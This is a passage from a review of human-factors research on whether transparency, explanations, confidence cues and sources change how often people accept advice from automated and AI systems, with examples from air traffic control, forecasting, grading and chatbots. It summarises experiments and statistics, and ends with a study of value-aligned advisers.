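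probability of acceptance = Φ((1.5 − gap) ÷ error) − Φ((−1.5 − gap) ÷ error)

"Error" is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a true gap of 0.5 miles and an error of 2, the formula gives Φ(0.5) − Φ(−1), or 0.69 − 0.16, which is 53%.

| True gap between advised and preferred separation | Accepts with heading line only | Accepts with full display |
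|---|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | 53% | 98% |
| 2.5 miles | 29% | 2% |

When the display shows only the heading line, the controller often rejects advice that would suit her and sometimes accepts advice that wouldn't. The full display almost doubles her acceptance of advice that closely matches her preferences and nearly eliminates her acceptance of advice that matches them poorly, even though the advice and her preferences are the same.

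The example also shows how transparency could greatly change which controllers accept the advice without producing a main effect. Suppose 37 out of 100 controllers have a gap of 0.5 miles and the other 63 have a gap of 2.5 miles. With the heading line, about 38 accept, of whom 20 have the small gap and 18 the large one. With the full display, about 38 still accept, but nearly all of them have the small gap. If half the controllers had the small gap, showing the full display instead of the heading line would raise acceptance from 41% to 50%. If only a quarter had it, acceptance would fall from 35% to 26%.

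An experiment that compares only average acceptance could therefore find that transparency raises it, lowers it or has no effect, depending on who takes part and what the software recommends. The lack of a main effect in MAHALO fits this mechanism, but it fits equally well with a display that makes no difference to anyone. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare controllers whose preferences are close to the advice with those whose preferences are further from it.

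### Controllers near to and far from the advice

Westin and colleagues made this comparison for the optimised advice. They measured how far each controller's average separation when working alone was from the advised separation. They divided the controllers at each site into a closer half and a farther half, with nine people in each half in Italy and seven in Sweden.

The two halves differed most clearly in the Italian conflict B with the full display. The median change to the advised separation was 0 miles in the closer half and 2.57 miles in the farther half (p < 0.001). The closer half also accepted the advice more readily (p = 0.014). In the Swedish conflict B with the full display, the median changes were 1.05 miles for the closer half and 3.24 miles for the farther half (p = 0.038). Both Swedish groups reduced the separation, which fits the unusually wide separation that the optimised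 advice gave there.

In the Italian conflict A, the farther half agreed with the advice more than the closer half did when they saw only the heading line (p = 0.031). With the full display, the closer half agreed more, although this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.094). This reversal might occur if some controllers learned from the text that the advice suited them less well than they had thought. But that wouldn't explain why the farther half agreed more when they saw only the heading line.

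Controllers who prefer a different separation will tend to change the advice whatever the display shows, so a difference between the halves is only evidence that alignment affects acceptance. If the mismatch explanation is right, this difference should also grow as the display shows more. Westin and colleagues compared the halves separately for each display and did not test whether the difference grew. In the Italian conflict B, for instance, the closer half also accepted more of the advice with the two simpler displays, but those differences were not significant. A significant result with one display and a nonsignificant one with another don't establish that the displays had different effects, especially with nine people in each half.

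The number of comparisons also makes it hard to know how much weight to give the significant results. Seven measures, three displays and two conflicts at each of two sites allow 84 comparisons between the halves. Eleven had a p-value of 0.05 or less, when about four would be expected by chance. Some of the eleven probably reflect the same response, since a controller who changes an advisory a lot is also likely to say it doesn't resemble her own solution. Six of the differences appeared with the full display and four with the heading line alone, including the one in which the farther half agreed more. This favors the mismatch explanation only slightly. In the Swedish conflict B, the halves differed significantly in how well they understood the advice and how similar they found it only with the display that showed the least.

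The researchers also chose the split after noticing that the controllers' preferred separations tended to form two clusters. This was a reasonable way to explore the data, but it makes the result a hypothesis that another experiment would need to test. That experiment could first measure each controller's preferred separation, then assign advice that differs from it by set amounts and vary only whether the display states the separation figure.

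Such a design would also help rule out another explanation. Cocchioni and colleagues point out that controllers could use the Solution Space Diagram to work out their own solutions or adjust the software's. A controller might therefore change more advisories because the diagram made alternatives easier to find, even if she learned nothing new from it about the software's aims. In MAHALO, the text never appeared without the diagram, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The closer half of the Italian controllers had the same diagram but made only small changes to the advice, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

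Each controller also faced the same two conflicts nine times, so controllers may have settled on a solution after a few runs and paid less attention to later advice. The researchers varied the order of the runs, which spreads the effects of practice across the conditions but doesn't remove them. As in the replay experiments, nobody asked controllers for a first choice before showing the advice, so the results measure acceptance rather than influence.

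### Is lower acceptance a failure?

Controllers in the invented example make better-informed choices with the full display even when they accept less advice. Discussing their own results, Westin and colleagues similarly argue that transparency should help a controller decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding need not lead to more agreement. In air traffic control, which advice is optimal depends partly on the controller. Someone managing a busy sector might reasonably prefer a wide separation that needs little monitoring, while the software recommends a shorter route. This complicates designers' common hope that transparency will raise acceptance of optimal advice and lower acceptance of poor advice.

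Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that controllers benefit most from highly personalised advice with little transparency, and that transparency isn't needed as long as the system does the right thing. The evidence for this combination is weak, since the displays had no significant main effect and the personal advice did worse than the optimised advice in one of the four cases. It is also hard to guarantee in practice that the system does the right thing, and a controller may need information about the advice to check it. MAHALO didn't include deliberately faulty advice, so it couldn't test how well controllers would detect errors with each display.

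Their own guidelines are more cautious than this conclusion. They recommend concentrating transparency on cases where the software and the controller would act differently, or where the controller has trouble understanding the advice. The mismatch explanation suggests that more information is also most likely to lower acceptance in these cases.

### When explanations cost time

ARTIMATION, another European project from about the same time, also compared a plain display with more informative ones. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested the displays with 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students who had almost finished their training (*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, 2024). The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate solutions and repeatedly selects, alters and combines the better ones.

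The plain display, which the researchers called the "black box", showed the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. A heat map added green and red areas to show which of the routes the algorithm explored were safe and which would cause a conflict. A storyboard instead showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the latest point at which the controller could act. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposal for up to a minute, then drew the solution they would use.

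Participants found the black box more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001). Acceptability meant liking the interface and wanting to use the tool in future, not carrying out a particular advisory. The preference came mainly from the experts, all 11 of whom favoured the black box when interviewed. Students found every display more acceptable than the experts did. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between displays, although six of the ten preferred the black box.

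The experts mostly gave practical reasons for their choice. The black box was simple, let them decide faster and resembled the tools they already used. Participants also worried that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen and that the storyboard took too long to read. These problems would arise even if the advice matched a controller's preferences exactly, so ARTIMATION's results don't confirm the mismatch explanation. They suggest that transparency can also make a tool less attractive by taking up time and screen space.

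The black box also told controllers more than the plainest display in MAHALO did. It gave the smallest distance between the aircraft, which MAHALO's controllers saw as a number only in the full text display. In preferring the black box, the experts declined further detail about the alternatives, but they still had the number they needed to compare the advice with their own preferred separation.

The interviews suggest that mismatches mattered. Experts tended to compare the software's solution with their own and to treat their own as the standard. Students were more likely to treat the two as equals, and those who said that a different solution made them doubt their own were mostly students. One participant was reluctant to accept any solution that wasn't his because he might not be able to recover quickly if something went wrong. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*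 (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on both projects, reports that users rejected some valid solutions simply because the solutions didn't fit their strategy. It recommends reserving transparency for tasks without time pressure, such as planning.

A later analysis of the ARTIMATION data seems to contradict the preference for the black box. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) compared only the black box and the heat map. They report that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048), and that brain recordings showed lower mental workload (p = 0.034).

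Both papers report willingness or acceptability using the same two questionnaire items and a group of the same size and make-up, but they found opposite effects. Hurter and colleagues report that the black box scored about one point higher than the heat map on both items, on a five-point scale. Leaving out the storyboard can't explain the reversal, because it wouldn't change the order of the other two displays. The questionnaire results are therefore poor evidence for either display until someone resolves the discrepancy. The experts' preference for the black box is better supported, since Cartocci and colleagues also report it in their summary of the interviews.

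The workload result is harder to interpret. Cartocci and colleagues attribute the lower workload to the heat map making the advice easier to process. But they had no data on how quickly or accurately participants resolved conflicts, so they couldn't check whether the lower workload came with better decisions. They also didn't measure whether participants followed the advice more often.

### When do controllers want an explanation?

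Most of these experiments gave all controllers the same explanations, whether or not they wanted them. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) instead asked eight licensed air traffic control officers (ATCOs) from four countries when they would need an explanation. The interviewers described a busy sector in which an AI system proposes to turn one aircraft and change the altitude of another. They then presented 11 situations, such as disagreeing with the advice or having to write a report about it afterwards.

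All eight controllers said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven said they wouldn't need an explanation for it. The eighth wanted one available on request. When they disagreed with the advice, they were more likely to reject it than accept it, but only half wanted an explanation. Some thought an explanation could reveal something they had missed and change their decision. Others saw little point in studying the reasons for advice they had already rejected, particularly when time was short.

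Doubting the system didn't necessarily make controllers want explanations, either. Five of the eight said they wouldn't need one if they were unsure whether to trust a new system, and one argued that a distrustful controller would be sceptical of the explanation too. But all eight wanted explanations when documenting their decisions, and six wanted them when trying to learn from the AI or understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. The other two thought such explanations mattered more after work than during live traffic. Fennedy and colleagues asked about imagined situations, and eight people are too few to estimate how common these views are. Still, the answers suggest that a controller's need for an explanation depends on what she is trying to do as well as on whether she agrees with the AI.

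The effect also depends on what the explanation contains. In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2025) surveyed 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts about a future system that would route drones around an airport. They asked how useful 20 kinds of information would be in a simple situation, a complex one and one in which the software failed to find a route. Some items described the proposed route, its purpose and its likely outcome, which they call operational transparency. Others showed how the algorithm had searched for the route, which they call engineering transparency.

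Both groups rated operational information as more useful (p < 0.01). One controller wanted to know why the software recommended a route and what its disadvantages were, but did not need to know how it had found the route. Participants were most interested in the algorithm's inner workings when the software failed, because they wanted to know what had gone wrong, and least interested when traffic was complex and they worried about having too much to read. More than a quarter of the controllers would have chosen never to display the inner workings.

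The participants filled in a questionnaire without using a working system, so their answers show what they expected to find helpful. The job also differed from the one in MAHALO, because the operator would supervise drones while someone else handled crewed aircraft. Even so, the controllers thought it particularly important to know where two aircraft would come closest and how far apart they would be. Westin and colleagues think similar information may lead controllers to change advice, so giving controllers what they ask for might also lead them to accept fewer advisories as given.

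## In other settings, when does transparency raise reliance, lower it or improve it?

Tasks such as forecasting demand, pricing a used car or answering a factual question usually have a best answer, so experiments on them can show whether transparency helps people tell right advice from wrong, as well as whether it changes how much advice they follow. When a controller changes an advisory, it is harder to tell whether the advice was wrong, because the controller may have chosen another safe solution.

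The effects of transparency vary widely. People used a forecast less after learning that it came from a simple average, even though no better forecast was available. In other experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow advice, whether or not it was right. Judgment improved most clearly when people could check the system's reasons against the facts of the task, or when the system flagged its likely errors, but even then people accepted many errors.

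### Disappointing explanations

A large equipment manufacturer had a new tool that told planners which spare parts to stock. The company decided to explain the algorithm to the planners, expecting them to follow the tool more closely. The researchers who built the tool were less sure and tested this expectation in Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*.

In their main experiment, 509 online participants saw charts of demand for ten products over ten periods and forecast each product's demand in the eleventh. They then received an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. One group learned only that the forecast came from an algorithm. Another learned that the algorithm had averaged demand over the ten past periods. A third learned that it was a neural network, a model that passes data through layers of calculations, and saw the calculations that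 produced the forecast. All three groups received the same forecasts because the two methods gave identical results for these products.

| | No explanation | Explained as an average | Explained as a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Average error of final forecast | 111 units | 135 units | 107 units |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |

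Compared with no explanation, the description of the average lowered the weight of advice (p < 0.001) and the description of the neural network raised it (p = 0.019). Demand fluctuated randomly around a constant level, so the average was the best forecast anyone could make from the chart. The group that understood the algorithm best therefore made the worst forecasts. The algorithm's error was 66 units, and all three groups would have forecast more accurately if they had adopted its advice outright.

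Haubitz and colleagues think people expect an algorithm to be fairly sophisticated, so when they learn that this one only takes an average, they conclude that its advice isn't worth much. To test this, the researchers asked participants in the two groups that had read an explanation how appropriate the algorithm's complexity was for the task. Among those who found it too simple, each further point on the seven-point scale went with a drop of about 0.15 in the weight of advice. Among those who found it too complex, the rating made no significant difference. Once the researchers controlled for these ratings, it no longer mattered which explanation a participant had read.

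However, participants gave the ratings after making their final forecasts. Some may have ignored the advice for another reason and then justified this by calling the algorithm too simple. Others may have discounted the advice without feeling disappointed, because they learned it was an average and thought they had already allowed for that by looking at the chart. Explaining why an average works best for steady demand might have helped in either case.

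The result for simple algorithms is well supported. *Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which explaining a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm helped people understand it, but made them value its advice less, use it less and perform worse. The researchers also ran a spare-parts exercise in a class of 450 students, about 95% of whom had said they would want to know how an algorithm worked. Those who received an explanation followed the algorithm's advice less often than those who didn't. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the main study, adds a second experiment with a different complex algorithm. It concludes that the effect of transparency depends on whether a person thinks the algorithm is too simple for the task, whatever its actual complexity.

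### How much should a system reveal?

People can also be disappointed by an algorithm's result. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec studied 103 people taking an online course who graded their own essays and also received grades from classmates. An algorithm combined the classmates' grades, correcting for those who graded harshly or inaccurately. One group of learners saw only their final grade. A second group also read a short description of the correction. A third group saw the description, the original grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them. Kizilcec measured all three groups' trust in the grading system on a scale from 0 to 6.

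| | Final grade only | With description of the correction | With description and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only the final grade, those with a disappointing grade trusted the system much less than the others. The description removed this gap, but also showing the original grades brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused people or drew their attention back to the result they disliked. The same thing had happened in a class whose teaching assistants graded with different severity. Students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, then became upset again when they saw the grades before and after it.

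Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide neither too little information nor too much. The experiment is weak evidence that a middle amount is generally best, because the three conditions differed in the kind of information as well as the amount. The description presented the correction as a way to remove bias, which may have reassured people even if they didn't understand it. The trust score also included a question about how well people understood the grading, so a confusing display would lower the score directly. Each condition had only 30 to 39 learners. They had no advice to accept or reject, so the results concern trust and can't show what would happen to reliance.

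Both studies suggest that the same information can affect people differently depending on what they expected. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, similarly found that transparency made some users think an emotion-detection system was more accurate and others think it was less accurate.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Explanations can persuade people to accept bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI was more accurate than both the person and the two working together. In that situation, people can improve by deferring to the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets. Working with the AI made people more accurate. Explanations didn't add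 to that improvement, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 75% of the advice was right. The researchers varied whether participants saw explanations and whether they saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Participants saw the advice alongside the car's details, so the results measure how often they followed it, not how often it changed their minds.

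| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| With separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

The fuller display made participants follow both right and wrong advice more often, so the difference between the two rates barely changed. A larger difference would have indicated that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Their accuracy still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%, because most of the advice was right. They would have reached 75% by following all of it. Across the whole experiment, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so rejecting advice lowered their accuracy overall.

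When the separate assessments agreed, showing them lowered participants' rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, but when they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation but not disagreement as a warning. Agreement was weaker confirmation than it looked, because the same language model had produced both assessments and could have made the same mistake twice.

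Explanations raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate for wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which wasn't a significant increase. The two increases didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Mishra and colleagues suggest that neither addition gave participants new evidence about the car. For example, someone who reads that the mileage justifies the price still has to know what a car with that mileage is worth.

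### Comparing the software's reasons with the facts

In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the display does give people a way to find errors. In the study, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and the weight of each factor changed from mission to mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could change the figures. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

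The plain display showed the map, the original figures and their weights. The fuller one added bar charts of the scores the software had calculated, with symbols for the conditions it had taken into account. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, a rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the two. But finding a mistake wasn't enough reason to reject the advice, because the software also made harmless mistakes in some of the missions where its recommendation was right.

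Each student completed 100 missions with each display. With the fuller display, they accepted correct advice more often (p < 0.001), made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. They rejected wrong advice about as often with either display.

The researchers measured how well students told right advice from wrong with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

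Here z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability x. Suppose a student using the plain display accepts 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. If the fuller display leads her to accept 88% of right advice and still 30% of wrong advice, her d′ rises to about 1.7. She is better at telling right advice from wrong, even though she catches no more errors, and she agrees with the software more often overall. Tatasciore and colleagues found both better discrimination and more frequent agreement in their experiment. The average improvement in d′ was modest, between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations.

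This is a better result than in the used-car experiment, where people also followed more of the wrong advice. But transparency didn't help operators catch mistakes, possibly because it's easier to confirm a correct calculation than to notice that a symbol is missing.

The effect of transparency may also depend on how reliable people expect the software to be. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), who told participants in advance how reliable the software would be. The fuller display helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that people didn't examine the display closely when they thought the software was usually right. Prompting people to look more closely may not fix this. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) again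 found that transparency improved accuracy on the vehicle task, but telling participants to slow down and check the display when their trust was inappropriate didn't improve it further.

These displays don't always help. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that greater transparency in a similar task led people to accept more wrong advice and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. The favourable experiments also had conditions that many workplaces lack. In the 2024 experiment, for example, the students had only one task and learned after every mission whether they and the software had been right.

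### Can a display replace checking?

A person who sees the reasons for software's advice may feel less need to look at anything else. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues) studied this with 12 airline pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots acted as ground staff who had to find new airports for several aircraft under time pressure. Software recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. One version showed only the recommendation and basic details such as the runway's length. A second added the estimated chance of landing on the first attempt, and a third also gave reasons for that estimate. With every version, pilots could open the weather reports and airport charts to check the recommendation.

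Pilots checked these documents for 62% to 65% of the aircraft with the basic display, but for only 28% to 44% with the other two (p = 0.015). They also trusted the software more with those two displays. The estimated chance of success seems to have caused most of the drop in checking, since adding the reasons had little further effect.

The estimate reassured pilots only when it was high. When the software had found a low-risk airport, pilots who saw the estimate looked at alternatives about half as often as those who didn't. When even the best airport was risky, pilots looked at alternatives in about three-quarters of cases, whether or not they saw the estimate. They also followed the recommendation less often for these aircraft (p = 0.046), even though the software had found no better option.

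According to the paper's abstract, pilots agreed with the software more as transparency increased, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). The researchers also didn't measure whether the pilots made the right decisions. By the software's own calculations, every recommendation was the best available, so pilots who stopped checking saved time with no apparent downside. The experiment can't show whether they would have missed a bad recommendation, which is the main danger of replacing checks with an estimate.

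### Warning people about likely errors

An estimate that varies from case to case could also help people decide when to check the AI's advice. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of information about an AI's strengths and weaknesses. They asked 272 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Most participants had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and all participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

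| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

For the last group, the researchers trained a second model to predict where the first would make mistakes. It sorted individuals into categories, and the display showed how often the first model was right about people in the same category. Only this group and the one that saw confidence scores did significantly better than people working alone. Both groups' average accuracy was also slightly above the AI's 80%, which people can't achieve just by following it more often.

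Showing people the AI's overall accuracy, which was the same for every prediction, raised the odds that they followed right advice by about a third. It raised the odds that they followed wrong advice by about as much, but that increase wasn't significant. Confidence scores doubled the odds that people followed right advice. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was suitably low, the scores reduced the odds that people followed it by about 40%. Showing the AI's accuracy for similar people had much the same effects as showing confidence scores. Behzad and colleagues suggest that it was slightly better than confidence scores at helping people decide when to trust the AI, but the difference wasn't significant.

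These warnings also made people more likely to follow some of the AI's errors. By design, half of the AI's wrong predictions came with misleadingly high confidence. The confidence scores nearly tripled the odds that people followed these predictions, and the figures for similar people nearly doubled those odds. Such information therefore helps only to the extent that it identifies the AI's mistakes.

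Confidence information did not improve accuracy in the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. Half of the students saw advice labelled as either "highly" confident, which was right 90% of the time, or "somewhat" confident, which was right 60% of the time. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Even the less confident advice was usually right, so students could benefit from the label only by checking that advice more carefully. The fuller display gave them a way to check it, but was no more helpful when confidence was low.

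### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and some also link to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both features with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers prepared the chatbot's answers with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, and varied whether each answer included an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

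| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This was because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

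People need to read a source to benefit fully from it, but few participants did. They opened at least one link in 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Those who opened a link spent about two minutes on the question, compared with one minute for those who didn't. When the chatbot was wrong, 37% of those who opened a link answered correctly, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Part of this difference may be because more careful people opened links. Even with a link open, most people still gave the chatbot's wrong answer in these cases. The links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or broken ones might make wrong answers look more trustworthy.

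Some explanations made mistakes easier to find because they contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three explanations had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't created them deliberately, so differences between the questions may account for part of the effect.

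Kim and colleagues distinguish explaining why an answer is correct from explaining how the model arrived at it. Chatbots give the first kind of explanation, but many of the 16 people in a preliminary study mistook it for the second, particularly when the answer went step by step or cited sources. According to research the paper cites, a model's explanation often doesn't reflect the process that produced its answer. Readers can still check whether the stated facts are true and support the conclusion, as they would with a person's argument.

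### What explains the differences?

Prior expectations help explain why people react differently to the same information. They fit the forecasting results, in which people discounted an algorithm they considered too simple, and the grading results, in which transparency mattered mainly to people with disappointing grades. But prior expectations can't explain why sources made people agree with right answers more and wrong answers less, because participants didn't know in advance which answers were wrong. Transparency can have that effect only if the information it provides differs between right and wrong advice.

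Whether people can check a reason therefore seems important. Students could check the vehicle software's calculations against the map, while car buyers learned more about the AI's assessment but little that would help them test it. However, the average in the forecasting experiment was the easiest reason to check, and people still relied on it less than they should have. They could confirm that the algorithm had calculated the average correctly without knowing that an average was the right thing to calculate. Similarly, a controller whose display shows that the software prefers a different separation from hers can see the difference without learning which is better.

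People may not always check AI advice, even when they can, because checking takes time and effort. Reading a source took about an extra minute, and most people never did it, whereas anyone who read an explanation could notice a contradiction without extra effort. The vehicle display made checking quicker, and students decided faster with it. But none of these experiments varied the time or effort needed for checking while keeping the information the same. For example, the vehicle display also contained more information than the plain one, so its benefits can't be attributed to speed alone.

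The accuracy of the advice determines whether following more of it improves decisions. For a choice between two options, the effect of a new display on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = p × (increase in following right advice) − (1 − p) × (increase in following wrong advice)

Here p is the share of advice that is right. Setting the change to zero gives the value of p above which the display helps. The table applies this to the results of Mishra and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. For the effect of explanations, it uses the answers without sources, and for the effect of sources, it uses the answers without explanations.

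| Addition to the display | Following right advice | Following wrong advice | Improves accuracy if advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments of a car | +4.9 points | +6.1 points | More than 55% of the time |
| Explanations of car prices | +4.7 points | +2.3 points | More than 33% of the time |
| Explanations of factual answers | +11.0 points | +4.6 points | More than 29% of the time |
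| Sources for factual answers | +6.2 points | −10.0 points | At any accuracy |

These thresholds are rough because they assume that people would respond the same way if the advice became more or less accurate. But they show how an addition can improve people's decisions without improving their judgment. The separate assessments of cars led people to follow both wrong and right advice more often. The increase was larger for wrong advice, but accuracy still rose by about two points because 75% of the advice was right.

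The operator's ability also limits how much she can gain. The car buyers rejected almost a third of the right advice, so they had plenty to gain from following more of it. Suppose an expert already follows 95% of right advice and only 10% of wrong advice. If 75% of the advice is right, she makes the right decision about 94% of the time. If a display persuaded her to follow all the advice, this would fall to 75%.

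## What has to match: the recommendation, the reasons, the errors or the style?

In the air traffic control experiments, researchers mostly tested whether advice matched the controller's own solutions. An adviser can also resemble a person by giving reasons she agrees with, making mistakes she would make, or doing a job the way she would.

Studies of everyday dilemmas, prediction tasks, driving and a board game have looked separately at matches in recommendations, reasons, errors and style. Their results differ enough that "people prefer aligned advice" means little unless we specify what is aligned with what.

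### Agreeing on the decision or on the reasons

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues separated decisions from reasons in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, an online study of 121 people in the US and the UK. Participants first completed a standard values questionnaire, rating how much they resembled the people in 21 short descriptions. They then read eight dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. In one, a best friend's 30th birthday party clashes with preparing for an important work presentation. The researchers assumed that someone who scored higher on benevolence (care for friends and family) than on achievement would favour the party.

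Three chatbots replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows what the chatbots recommended to someone who put benevolence first and how often participants chose each type of chatbot across all the dilemmas.

| The adviser matched | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Your friend has always supported you and needs you there | 31% |
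| Decision only | Go to the party | Keeping commitments under pressure builds your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home and prepare | You'll be a better friend if you don't turn up exhausted | 40% |

Participants chose the adviser that shared only their reasons more often than the one that shared both their reasons and their decision (p = 0.006) or the one that shared only their decision (p = 0.002). It was more popular because it recommended a different option from the other two. Those two gave different reasons for the same recommendation, and participants chose them about equally often (p = 0.54). Matching reasons therefore made no detectable difference when the recommendation stayed the same, which is evidence against the idea that people care more about shared reasons than shared decisions.

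Park and colleagues suggest that people who ask for advice may want to consider an alternative, especially one that appeals to their values. To test whether this appeal mattered, the study would have needed a fourth adviser that recommended the other option for reasons the participant didn't share.

Another, simpler explanation is that two of the three advisers recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, so people who preferred that option had to divide their choices between them. Together, these two advisers received 60% of the choices. If participants had picked an option by tossing a coin and then chosen at random among the advisers recommending it, these two would have received about 50%, and the reasons-only adviser, the only one recommending the other option, would have received the rest. By that standard, participants leaned toward the option their values favoured.

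This explanation is more plausible if participants saw little difference between the two advisers that agreed. In a separate check of the replies, 42 people could nearly always identify the recommendation (98%) and the value behind it (94%). But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at 3.02 on a scale from 1 (the same) to 5 (clearly different).

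The researchers also inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do themselves. Someone who puts friendship first may still think she should stay home and prepare, in which case the reasons-only adviser would have matched both her reasons and her decision. Participants' comments fit this possibility. Of the 95 who explained which adviser they preferred overall, 31 said it matched their own views or choices. Ten of those 31 had picked the adviser that supposedly opposed their decision, and nine the one that supposedly matched them completely.

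The sample may also have influenced the result. Of the 121 participants, 107 valued concern for others above personal success, so in half of the dilemmas the reasons-only adviser gave most participants a caring reason for the self-interested option. For example, it recommended taking a well-paid job at a company with questionable ethics to push for better conduct from the inside. Participants' preference for this adviser was stronger in these dilemmas than in the others. They may have liked having a respectable reason to do what benefited them. If so, the result wouldn't tell us much about alignment in general.

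### Asking for advice and handing over the task

Participants then considered using the same advisers for six new tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities or choosing job candidates. For each task, they said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and chose between writing a reply themselves and letting an adviser draft one. They didn't see what the advisers would say, so they had to rely on their earlier impressions.

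The preference for the reasons-only adviser disappeared. Among participants who chose an adviser, the gap between this adviser and the one that matched on both shifted by 12.9 percentage points in favour of the full match (p = 0.001). But no adviser was significantly more popular than another in any of the three roles, so the study shows that the old preference weakened, not that a new one replaced it.

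The fully matched adviser's lead over the reasons-only adviser was smallest when participants chose one to act for them, at 1.6 points, compared with 6.7 for consulting and 8.9 for drafting. Disagreement may be useful from an adviser whose recommendations a person can ignore, but risky from one that puts its own decisions into effect. If that explained the shift, the lead should have been largest for acting. None of these leads was significant, but they don't support the idea that people look for a closer match as they hand over more control. The shift may have happened because participants were now choosing without any advice in front of them.

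Participants refused all three advisers more often as the adviser's role grew, in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about acting. The consulting and acting figures come from the same six tasks, so the choice of task is unlikely to explain the difference between them. People with more clearly ranked values, for whom a questionnaire can be used to identify aligned advice with more confidence, were also more likely to refuse. The third of participants with the strongest priorities refused drafting help in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

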